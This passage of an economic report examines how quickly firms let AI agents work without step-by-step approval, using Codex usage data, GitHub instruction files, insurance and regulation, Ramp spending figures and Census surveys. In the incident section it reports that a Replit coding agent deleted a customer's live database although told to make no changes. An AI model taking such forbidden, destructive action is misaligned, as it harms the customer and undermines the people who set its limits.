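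OpenAI's closest equivalent is the Codex study. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently run about 71 agent-hours a day, an average of about three agents running at any moment. In one week, 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once. Nobody can approve every step of five agents at once, so these employees must be supervising them loosely. Outside the company, 67% of users with business accounts never ran two at once.

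People outside OpenAI are also delegating longer tasks to agents. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. However, the study did not record whether Codex succeeded at these requests. Johnston and colleagues also excluded non-interactive runs, such as those started by a script, from their runtime figures, although these are the runs most likely to be unattended.

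### Agents with standing instructions

Writing reusable instructions for an agent is stronger evidence of delegation than a single conversation, because the writer has decided to hand over a type of task. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) analysed 887,568 files of such instructions from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used a language model to measure how similar each file's description was to each of 17,951 work tasks in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. They averaged the results to score 748 occupations, of which computer programmers scored highest and oral surgeons lowest.

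The index had a rank correlation of 0.56 with a measure of what AI could learn to do, 0.47 with a measure of what available tools could speed up, and only 0.26 with people's observed use of Claude. Lee and colleagues suggest that people write instructions only where agents can do the work reliably. If so, new instruction files could show where use will grow next.

The same correlations could have less interesting explanations. The capability measure also comes from O\*NET task descriptions, so both indexes may simply favour work that people do on computers. The measure of Claude use is close to zero for about half of all occupations, so ranking those occupations adds mostly noise. The index counts a file that nobody uses as much as one that runs every hour, and the files do not show whether anyone checks the output. The study describes its index as a record of early adopters. Measuring the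 index every few months would be more informative than a single reading, because a sudden rise in files for accounting or insurance would be hard to explain as noise.

Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, the index falls as pay rises. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may be because the work is hard to describe in advance or because professionals choose not to automate it. Many of these professionals also need permission from people outside their firm.

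### Permission from outside the firm

A firm that lets an agent act alone usually remains liable for the result. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, or try to recover any damages they pay from their supplier, though the supplier's contract may limit the amount.

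Insurance can make that risk bearable. Suppose an agent makes a $2 million mistake on one claim in a million. For the invented claims firm in "Why adoption can jump after years of slow growth", which handles 10,000 claims a year, such mistakes add only $2 to the average cost of a task. The firm would suffer one about once a century, but it could be bankrupted by it. An insurer with a thousand such customers would expect about ten of these losses a year and could set a premium to cover them. If insurers exclude such losses, the owner may insist on human approval even when leaving the agent unsupervised would cost less on average.

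The insurance industry has begun to cover some losses from AI while also making it easier to exclude them. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurers' main worry is that one fault could produce claims from thousands of firms at once, because they use the same few models. An insurer cannot spread that risk across its customers.

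Some professions require a qualified person to take responsibility for the work. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to do most of the work of recovering small debts. The system must get the client's approval before each step and may not propose case law, and named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces.

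A Utah pilot announced in January 2026 sets in advance when doctors can stop reviewing an AI system's prescription renewals. The system, made by Doctronic, can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system can renew drugs in that class without a doctor's approval. If the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. They could not rule out an error rate of one in 200, so the state would still need to look for harm after the reviews ended.

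In finance, firms often decide for themselves how much agents may do without supervision. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, listed agents acting without human validation and approval among the risks in its 2026 oversight report, and suggested that firms consider where to keep a human involved. Many firms in all sectors have yet to decide. Deloitte, which advises companies on AI, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders, and only 21% said their organisation had mature governance for agents, such as clear rules on which decisions need human approval.

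As agents improve, a rule that requires human review costs more relative to the losses it prevents. Suppose the claims firm's agent succeeds on 99.5% of tasks. Without checking, the firm gains $17.40 a task. If a regulator or insurer requires a $6 check of every task, the gain falls to $12.60, even after counting the savings from errors that checkers catch. Adoption then pays only for firms with at least 7,900 tasks a year, compared with 5,700 without the rule. Dropping the rule would make adoption profitable for every firm between those sizes.

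### How an incident could lengthen the lag

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Changes like these make unattended work safer, so a small incident may eventually shorten the adoption lag.

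A large incident could widen the lag if insurers, regulators or frightened executives brought back approval for every step. An error at one bank is also a warning to every other bank that uses the same model. If the length of tasks delegated to agents didn't grow for six months, the lag would increase by six months.

That increase could disappear quickly, because the firms would still have their connectors, clean data and trained staff, and removing an approval step can be as simple as changing a setting. Firms might be waiting only for one insurer or regulator to change its mind, so a government that saw little unattended work after an incident might wrongly conclude that it had years to prepare.

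### Indicators of looser supervision

| Indicator | What to record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per task | Human approvals for each completed task, for tasks of the same type and length | Employees may approve in bulk without reading |
| Unattended run length | How long a person would need for the work an agent completes between two human inputs | Agents that ask fewer questions may just be more careless |
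| Night and weekend use | The number of tokens used outside office hours, as well as their share | Some work arrives only on weekdays |
| Insurance terms | The share of policies that exclude agents, the price of cover and the supervision it requires | New insurers may underprice cover to win customers |
| Rules on human review | Tasks for which a regulator requires approval, and the conditions for dropping it | Firms may have been ignoring the old rule |

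Developers of agents could supply the first three from their own records. They could also report the share of runs started by a schedule or another program, which would resolve much of the uncertainty in Ramp's data. Features for starting runs this way already exist. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists scheduling and background sessions in Claude Code and automations in Codex, and describes a way of working in which agents take jobs from a queue and people step in only when something fails.

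Insurance terms and review rules are public or easy to collect, and they can change before firms' behavior does. Firms' internal standards could give similar warning if firms shared them. According to another reader of Kharazian's newsletter, AT&T has nearly 500 agent workflows in production, starts every one under human oversight, and allows more autonomy once accuracy reaches the mid-to-high 90s. If other large firms use similar thresholds, it would be useful to know how many workflows are just below them, because a single model release that raised accuracy from 94% to 97% could free hundreds of workflows from supervision within weeks.

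## What spending records and business surveys show

A firm that connects agents to its systems and then stops approving each step will usually pay for more AI. Payment records and business surveys can show whether ordinary firms are buying more AI, but both mostly count AI of every kind, from chatbot subscriptions to agents that settle insurance claims. Agents therefore account for only part of any rise.

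### How Ramp builds its index

More than 85,000 American businesses pay suppliers through Ramp's corporate cards and bill-payment software. To build its AI Index, Ramp uses software that reads the seller's name and the items on each receipt or bill. A firm counts as an adopter in any month it pays for at least one AI product or service, even a single $20 subscription.

In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports that 56.8% of these firms paid for AI in October 2026, up one percentage point from September. September's rate was about 12 points higher than a year earlier. It ranged from 80% in the information sector, which includes software, to 33% in hotels and restaurants, and was 66% among large businesses and 50% among small ones.

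Ramp acknowledges that its customers tend to be larger than most American firms, to grow faster and to take up technology sooner, although less than a tenth of them are software start-ups. Kharazian therefore treats them as a guide to where other businesses will go next. That seems more likely to hold for an accountancy firm than for a family restaurant.

The index also misses some AI use among its own customers. Ramp (2025) pointed out that employees use free tools and personal accounts. The St. Louis Fed notes that the index also misses AI features built into other software, which may be the most important omission for agents. If an accounting package gains an agent in an update, a firm can start delegating invoices to it without making any payment that Ramp would classify as AI.

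The first figures for each month can be wrong. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian reported that spending per employee among the top 1% of firms fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205, but warned that late transactions might change the figure. Ramp's later figure for August was $8,568, above the original July figure, so the reported fall was due to missing transactions.

### The median firm and the total

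The next table compares October's spending with the figures in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, published in June. It covers only firms that pay for AI, and the figures for the top groups are group medians.

| Firms paying for AI | Monthly AI spending per employee, June publication | October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | +43% |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 | +31% |
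| Top 1% | $7,449 | About $10,200 | +37% |

According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses supply about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from the sample. Most of that 1% are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Total spending would rise by about 80% if only these companies doubled their spending, but by about 20% if only the other 99% did. The smaller increase would be much better evidence that the adoption lag is closing for typical firms. Spending by software engineers, discussed in "Software development as an early test", can change the total substantially without any change at the median firm.

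Kharazian describes growth at the median firm as relatively sluggish, and in dollars it is. The median has risen by less than $5 since the June publication, compared with about $2,750 for the top 1%. In percentage terms, the median has grown faster. If the two readings are about five months apart, spending at the median firm is doubling roughly every ten months. At that pace, it would take about four and a half years (between five and six doublings) to reach what the top 10% spend now. But many firms will never have a reason to spend that much, and five months is a short period, during which Ramp's sample also grew from about 70,000 firms to 85,000.

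New adopters who start small pull the median down even if no firm cuts spending. Ramp could avoid this by publishing a second median that counts non-payers as zero. With 56.8% of firms paying, the median firm would rank only about an eighth of the way up from the lowest-spending payer, so its spending would be well below $16.32.

Spending per employee also doesn't show who within a firm uses AI. A firm with 50 employees that spends $16.32 per employee each month spends $816 in total. That could pay for 40 chatbot subscriptions at about $20 each, or for one programmer to run agents all day.

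### Price and quantity

Spending on tokens equals the number of tokens multiplied by their average price, so spending can stay flat while use rises quickly. Ramp publishes enough data to separate the two. In the week ending 23 October, its customers spent 8.9% more on tokens than in the week ending 25 September, and used 37.1% more of them. The change in average price is therefore

1.089 / 1.371 − 1 = −20.6%.

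Use grew about four times as fast as spending, and the difference is larger over a longer period. According to Ramp, the average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.56 in late October, so the same spending would have bought about twice as many tokens in late October.

The average price can fall partly because firms switch to cheaper models. Suppose a firm uses equal numbers of tokens from a model that costs $2 per million and one that costs $0.50, so it pays an average of $1.25 per million. If it moves half of the expensive model's work to the cheaper one, the average drops to about $0.88, a fall of 30%, even though neither supplier has cut its prices. Something similar is happening among Ramp's customers, some of which have made a cheaper model the company-wide default. A good cheap model affects a firm's decision to adopt in much the same way as a price cut.

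Tokens are an imperfect measure of work. An agent that rereads a long contract at every step uses more tokens than one that takes notes, and may achieve less. Ramp's token data also come only from customers that use its product for managing token bills, who are probably heavier users than average. (The same kind of records revealed the weekend dip described in "How much agents are allowed to do without supervision".)

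Subscriptions are the bigger problem for the median firm. Ramp's June publication compared the median of $11.38 with the price of one subscription, so a typical firm probably pays mostly by the seat. An employee on a flat monthly fee can go from asking two questions a week to delegating hours of work a day, and the firm's bill won't change until she reaches the plan's limit. Spending at the median firm therefore tracks how many seats it buys better than how much it delegates. OpenAI and Anthropic could fill this gap by publishing the number of tasks agents complete per seat at their median business customer.

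### AI company revenue and data-centre investment

Revenue is better evidence of use than investment is, since customers are paying for something they expect to use soon, but it is weak evidence of how widely AI is used. Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) grew at least ninetyfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% to about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Anthropic's revenue could grow so much faster because existing customers spent more, rivals' customers switched, and consumers and foreign companies also bought its products. Revenue from business customers outside the largest 1%, published with the number of those customers, would be much more useful for tracking the lag than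 total revenue.

Worldwide corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130% in a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That total covers acquisitions, share purchases and public offerings, so none of it is payment for using AI. In the same report, 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but in nearly all business functions, fewer than 10% had deployed agents.

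Spending on data centres also reflects expected future use. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. That September, OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle for computing capacity that starts to arrive in 2027. These commitments reflect the demand OpenAI expected several years later, so they don't show whether organisations such as hospitals were using agents in 2025.

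Investment in data centres is harder to interpret than orders for container cranes were, because a crane has only one use. A data centre can run agents for businesses, answer consumers' questions or train new models. Training better models increases agents' capabilities and may lengthen the lag. If companies build too many data centres, they will probably have to cut prices, which would make adoption cheaper and could shorten the lag. The amount of investment is therefore not enough to tell whether it will lengthen or shorten the lag.

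### The US Census Bureau's survey

The best figures for American businesses as a whole come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its sample contains about 1.2 million businesses in six groups of roughly 200,000, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The bureau surveys one group every two weeks, so it surveys each business every 12 weeks for a year. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 20,000 businesses answered each round in late 2025.

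With 20,000 answers and a rate near 25%, the standard error is at least 0.3 percentage points, so a half-point change between two surveys is weak evidence of a real change. Averaging six consecutive surveys reduces the noise and includes every group once. The next table shows these averages for the national figures in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied.

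| Six surveys ending | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Gain over the previous six |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 points |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 points |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 points |

Breadth is growing faster than it was at the start of the year, and at the latest pace the share would double in about 17 months. Some of the last gain may come from a change in who answered. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, the bureau draws a new sample every year, and the previous one ended on 26 July, so the last row covers only newly sampled businesses. But growth had already picked up before the sample changed.

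Large firms are well ahead. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated the same kind of average for each firm size, up to 4 October.

| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Fixed integration costs would explain the rise among larger firms, but not why the smallest firms are slightly ahead of those with five to nine employees. Very small firms are often young, and Allen cites research finding that young firms use AI more. A two-person business can also adopt a chatbot without connecting it to other systems.

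People have misread a short-term change in this survey before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", based on a fall from about 14% to 12% among firms with at least 250 employees. By the following autumn, AI use among firms of that size was rising steadily, though the survey question had become broader.

### Two changes in the question

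Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's survey asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, points out that a business that needs AI to make what it sells and one that has only automated its customer service could both be said to use AI. Kharazian argued in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the official rate of 3% to 9% was implausibly low. Ramp's own rate at the time was 46.6%.

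The bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate rose from about 10% to about 18%. Some of the increase may have been real growth that occurred while a government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November. But the rate has gained far less than eight points in any two months since, so most of the increase must have come from the new wording.

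Allen found that the rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, a difference that reflects how firms were using AI. The old question already covered lawyers and consultants who use AI to write reports, because reports are part of what they sell. It excluded marketing and administration, where manufacturers are more likely to use AI.

The second change followed an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence. Since 19 October 2026, the bureau has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also replaced technical examples, such as machine learning and natural language processing, with examples such as marketing, coding, pricing and customer service. The unfamiliar name might lead some firms to answer no, and the more recognisable examples might lead others to answer yes, so the effects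 could partly cancel out.

The first results under the new wording show no obvious break. The national rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new wording. It's better to compare each group of firms with its own answers 12 weeks earlier. On that basis, the rate rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points in those two surveys. In the four surveys before the change, the 12-week increase was between 2.1 and 3.2 points, although those comparisons span the switch to a new sample.

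More firms now seem to be unsure whether they use AI. Allen put the share answering "do not know" at 10% to 11% in late 2025. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports 13.9%, and stresses that nobody has established a link with the new name. If 25% of firms answer yes and 13.9% do not know, the true rate could be between 25% and about 39%. Confusion is one possible reason for the increase. Another is that suppliers are building agents into ordinary software, so a manager may not know whether the payroll program uses AI. A researcher could test this by checking whether the "do not know" share rose most in industries whose software had recently gained such features.

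### Whether firms' plans predict their use

The survey also asks whether a business expects to use AI in the next six months. If firms know their own plans, the share answering yes should rise before adoption does.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares firms' expectations of AI use since 2023 with actual use six months later. At first, AI spread more slowly than firms expected, then faster, and recently at about the expected rate. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that expectations were on average within two percentage points of actual use, but that their accuracy varied greatly between industries.

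An error of two percentage points is small when 21% of firms use AI, but it would be large when only 4% do. According to TechInformed, firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Starting from 3.7%, the share rose to about 4.2% instead of the expected 4.7%. That error is only half a percentage point, but firms had expected almost twice as much growth as occurred.

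Firms' later expectations were more accurate. Allen notes that around 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June. In the last quarter of 2025, slightly over 20% expected to use it, and just over 21% did by the second quarter of 2026. Firms in finance and professional services underestimated how much their use would grow.

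Firms' most recent expectations were too low. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Actual use rose from 19.8% to 24.6% in the six months to 4 October, before the question's wording changed, so even the highest expectation missed about a third of the increase.

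Expected use includes firms that already use AI, so the difference between expected and current use is the more useful figure. That difference seems to have stayed near three points from December to May, while actual use went on to rise by almost five. An early indicator mainly needs to show when growth is about to speed up, and the survey answers gave little sign of that.

Even a perfect six-month forecast would help only regulators that already have the powers they need. The question also asks only whether a firm will use AI at all. A bank that has a chatbot and plans to give agents control of its payments next spring would answer yes to both questions before and after the change.

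### How little most firms use it

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, most often to generate text. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. About nine in ten reported no effect on employment or on productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years.

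The 1.5 hours would be less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Hours of use may become a worse measure of depth as agents improve, however. An executive who spends an hour a day asking a chatbot for help counts as a heavy user. If she later spends five minutes a day giving the same work to an agent, her hours fall by more than 90% although she has delegated more. A survey could avoid this problem by asking how long the completed work would have taken a person.

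If firms have adopted AI broadly but not deeply, you would expect no measurable effects. The three-year period also includes a long stretch before capable agents existed, and an executive may not notice a gain of half a percent among other influences on sales. The Census Bureau's own survey that winter found much the same. Tabarrok reports that 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers had been almost identical two years earlier.

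The executives expected larger effects over the following three years, with productivity up 1.4% and employment down 0.7%. Employees surveyed in the United States expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, and firms' past intentions have not consistently predicted results. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms gave for adopting AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. In industries where more firms wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

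*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, has the best data on how widely AI is used within firms. It uses additional survey questions, which the bureau began asking in November 2025, about 15 business functions such as finance, marketing and human resources. About 18% of firms used AI in at least one function. Of those, 57% used it in three or fewer, so about 8% of all firms used it in four or more. The most common functions were sales and marketing, strategy, and IT.

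Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, so some employees evidently use AI where the firm itself has not adopted it. Workers mostly used generative AI to write, analyse documents and search for information, and two thirds of users relied on AI only to assist with tasks. This resembles using a chatbot more than using an agent with access to the firm's accounts.

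The study also found that firms were more likely to report AI-related job cuts if they used AI in more functions or invested more in related changes to their operations. The use of AI in workers' tasks had no significant link with cuts after the study accounted for those two factors. These are correlations, and only about 2% of firms reported cuts. Still, the number of functions in which firms use AI is probably a better early sign of serious effects than the number of employees who use a chatbot. The bureau has asked about individual functions only in occasional supplements, and the answers would be much more useful if it asked every quarter.

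### Why the adoption rates differ so much

Published adoption rates for roughly the same year range from 18% to nearly 90%. The next table draws on Allen's comparison of three American surveys, the sources above, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) for the McKinsey figure.

| Rate | Date | Who counts | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | December 2025 | American firms, each counted once (Census) | Use in any business function in the past two weeks |
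| 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same survey, weighted by employment | The same |
| 41% | November 2025 | American workers | Their own use of generative AI for work |
| 54% | November 2025 | American firms, weighted by employment; executives answer | The firm uses large language models |
| 56.8% | October 2026 | Ramp's customers | A payment for AI during the month |
| 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms in four countries; executives answer | The firm uses AI |
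| 78% | November 2025 | American firms, weighted by employment; executives answer | The firm uses any AI |
| Nearly 90% | May to June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries (McKinsey) | Regular use in at least one business function |

Weighting by firms or by workers changes the result because about 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 provide 56% of the jobs. Applying the October rates for each size of firm to those shares implies that about 23% of firms use AI and about 34% of workers are employed by a firm that does, though those workers may not use it in their own jobs.

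Allen thinks that differences in who the surveys sample and count probably explain most of the variation between their estimates. But weighting the Census Bureau's answers by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points between its 18% and the executives' 78%. The rest must come from the wording, who answers, and which firms respond. Suppose an insurer's marketing department uses a chatbot to draft leaflets. Its chief financial officer, asked whether the company uses AI, says yes, but the administrator who fills in the Census form may not know about the chatbot. Allen also suggests that firms used to the old Census question may still assume that the bureau wants to hear only about substantial use, and that executives may now feel pressure to report that they are using AI.

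Firm size does not explain Ramp's higher rate either. Half of Ramp's small customers pay for AI, while the Census Bureau finds that between 21% and 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees use it, though the two sources define small firms differently. The Census figure also includes free tools, so the gap would probably be wider if both sources counted only paid ones. Either Ramp's customers are unusually keen on AI or many firms fail to report their use to the Census Bureau, and probably both are true.

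Changes within one series are a more reliable guide to the lag than any of these levels. Ramp's and the Census Bureau's estimates of the share of firms using AI differ by more than 30 percentage points, but both have grown steadily over the past year. Neither series distinguishes agents from chatbots. The Census Bureau could begin to fix that by adding a question on whether software had completed any task in the past two weeks without a person approving each step.

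## Software development as an early test

Agents have spread further in software development than in other office work. According to Kharazian, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October 2026 AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Coding is therefore the best available case for learning which indicators moved first and how much warning they gave.

Agent use is also unusually easy to observe in software development. Programmers save each change to a project as a "commit" and submit finished work as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before merging it into the main code. Agents often sign their commits, and programmers often store instructions for agents alongside the code, so researchers can count agent use on GitHub without surveying programmers.

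### From first release to heavy use

Capable models and usable products arrived at almost the same time. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and by March the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks of about an hour. In May, according to Scientific American, OpenAI relaunched Codex as an agent that could work on many tasks in parallel.

In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues looked for traces of agents in 128,018 GitHub projects. Adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, when Claude Code came out, and again in mid-May. It slowed from September to December, then rose sharply at the start of 2026. The researchers link that rise to better models released late in 2025. The October figure in the table below comes from the same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

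Payments rose over the same winter. inter.capital, an investor's website, puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. According to Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, Anthropic said in February that business subscriptions had quadrupled since the start of the year. Ramp's engineering customers were also increasing their spending very quickly around then.

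The figures for the share of code written by AI are company statements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports a later figure from the S-1 that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives quarterly output figures for Anthropic. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code, using AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to do each contributor's work for a day.

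| Signal | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier time horizon | About 1 hour (March) | Nearly 5 hours (December) | At least 16 hours (May) | Up to 27 hours (November) |
| Agents released | Claude Code, Codex | | Cowork, for office work | |
| GitHub projects with traces of agents | | 15–19% (October) | 22–29% (February) | |
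| Claude Code's annualised revenue | | $1 billion (November) | $2.5 billion (February) | |
| Engineering spending on Ramp | | | Very fast growth | Below its summer peak (October) |
| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before Claude Code) | | Over 80% (May) | About 90% (October) |
| Code merged per person at Anthropic, against 2021–2024 | | 2.5 times (fourth quarter) | 5.8 times, then 8 times | |
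| Codex contributors' working days with over 24 hours' worth of output | 2% | About 1% | 5%, then 8% | |

Anthropic and OpenAI are extreme cases. For public code in general, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) estimated in February that Claude Code was writing 4% of commits on GitHub, and forecast more than 20% by the end of the year. By 1 December, 16.9% of recent public pull requests carried Claude Code's mark. Pull requests and commits are different units, so this does not settle the forecast, but the forecast was at least roughly right.

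Growth may have slowed since then. Amplifying (2026) found marks from any agent on 21% of sampled pull requests in August. The November edition of its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) also reported 21%, and the December edition reported 17.8%. The December drop is doubtful because pull requests from two well-known agents fell by 99% or more within four weeks, which looks more like a broken detector than a mass decision to stop using them.

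Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth fell from nearly 150% to 45%. The figures cover all of Anthropic's products, but engineering teams on Ramp were also spending less in October than at their summer peak. They were using more, which falling prices can explain.

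### Why coding went first

Almost every term in the adoption condition favours coding. A programmer's instructions, code and error messages are all text, so an agent can see most of what it needs, which raises its success rate. Automatic tests reduce the work of checking and the number of uncaught errors, and programmers can quickly undo many of the errors that remain.

The integration cost is also close to zero. Coding tools already accept typed commands, and a developer who wants an agent can usually install it herself. If the agent keeps breaking a project's conventions, she can write them into an instruction file. Free integration alone would make adoption worthwhile for the hypothetical claims firm in "Why adoption can jump after years of slow growth".

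Automatic tests probably helped AI models improve quickly at work that is easy to check, because model developers can use the tests to score millions of attempts during training. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

Part of coding's lead also comes from where suppliers put their effort. Fortune (2026) describes how Anthropic developed coding skills first and tried its products on technical customers before offering them to others. AI companies employ many programmers, so they could test coding agents in-house. Suppliers could now put more effort into accounting.

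Even within coding, adoption was much easier in projects started from scratch. In a companion study, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in 72% to 76% of projects created after August 2025, against 26% to 33% of older ones. In about 41% of the new projects that used agents, agents had assisted with more than a fifth of commits. Electric motors similarly helped most in factories built around them. The sample may overstate adoption in new projects, however, because a new project needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code to be included, which is easier to reach with an agent, and many of the new projects were themselves AI tools.

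### How other office work compares

The next table scores four other kinds of work on the same features, where 2 means mostly, 1 partly and 0 rarely. The scores are rough judgements.

| Feature | Software | Customer support | Accounting | Legal work | Clinical administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work is already text or data | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Automatic tests of the result | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
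| Mistakes are easy to reverse | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agents can use existing interfaces | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Users can do their own integration | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A support department can check whether a customer writes again about the same problem, but customers who have given up also stop writing. An accountant can find a missing payment by comparing the books with the bank statement, but this won't reveal an expense in the wrong category. A lawyer cannot test whether a clause will survive a dispute in five years. A hospital finds out whether an insurer has accepted a claim, but possibly weeks later, and some of the information it needs still arrives by phone or fax.

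The individual scores are more informative than the totals, because one missing feature can stop a firm from adopting agents. All four score zero on the last row, where coding has its clearest advantage. Those scores could all rise at once if agents become good enough at integration work to do for an accounts department what they did in the Bun and GitHub rewrites.

Direct evidence on these occupations is thin. At companies with Claude Enterprise accounts, people who use Claude for non-coding work average under $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also says in the filing that Cowork, its agent for office work, gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same age. That is a company's claim to investors, and Cowork had an easier start because many potential customers were already paying for Claude.

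### Customer support's sudden rise on Ramp

Customer support's share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. Engineering made up 72% in October, and all other departments combined made up less than 15%. If total spending outside support stayed the same, support's spending rose about 19-fold in those four months, doubling roughly every month.

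Support is a plausible second function, since it scores highest of the four in the table. Kharazian suggests that companies may be using models in customer service chatbots, but says support's spending has not grown on the scale that engineering's did early in the year.

A few buyers could have produced the whole increase. If classified spending is $100 million a month, the increase in support's share is worth about $12.5 million, which ten large retailers could account for by spending $1.25 million each. This is realistic because AI spending on Ramp is concentrated in a few firms.

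A change in bookkeeping would look similar. A company's finance team may charge a support chatbot's tokens to engineering while engineers are building it, then to the support department once it launches. Engineering's share would fall and support's would rise, even if the chatbot used no more tokens than before. Ramp introduced the departmental data only in November, so the record is too short to judge how often such shifts happen.

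Ramp could largely settle the question by publishing the number of firms with support spending each month, and support's share excluding the ten largest buyers. Weekend use is another check, because customers also write to support on Sundays. If support used 13.3% of tokens at an even rate all week, and Sunday's share of other tokens stayed at the third quarter's 6.3%, Sunday's overall share would rise to about 7.4%.

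It is too early to say that customer support is the second function to adopt agents. Even if the rise in spending is real and broad, some of the money may be going to chatbots that only answer questions. A support department has adopted agents once they issue refunds or change customers' orders.

### Benefits came later than adoption

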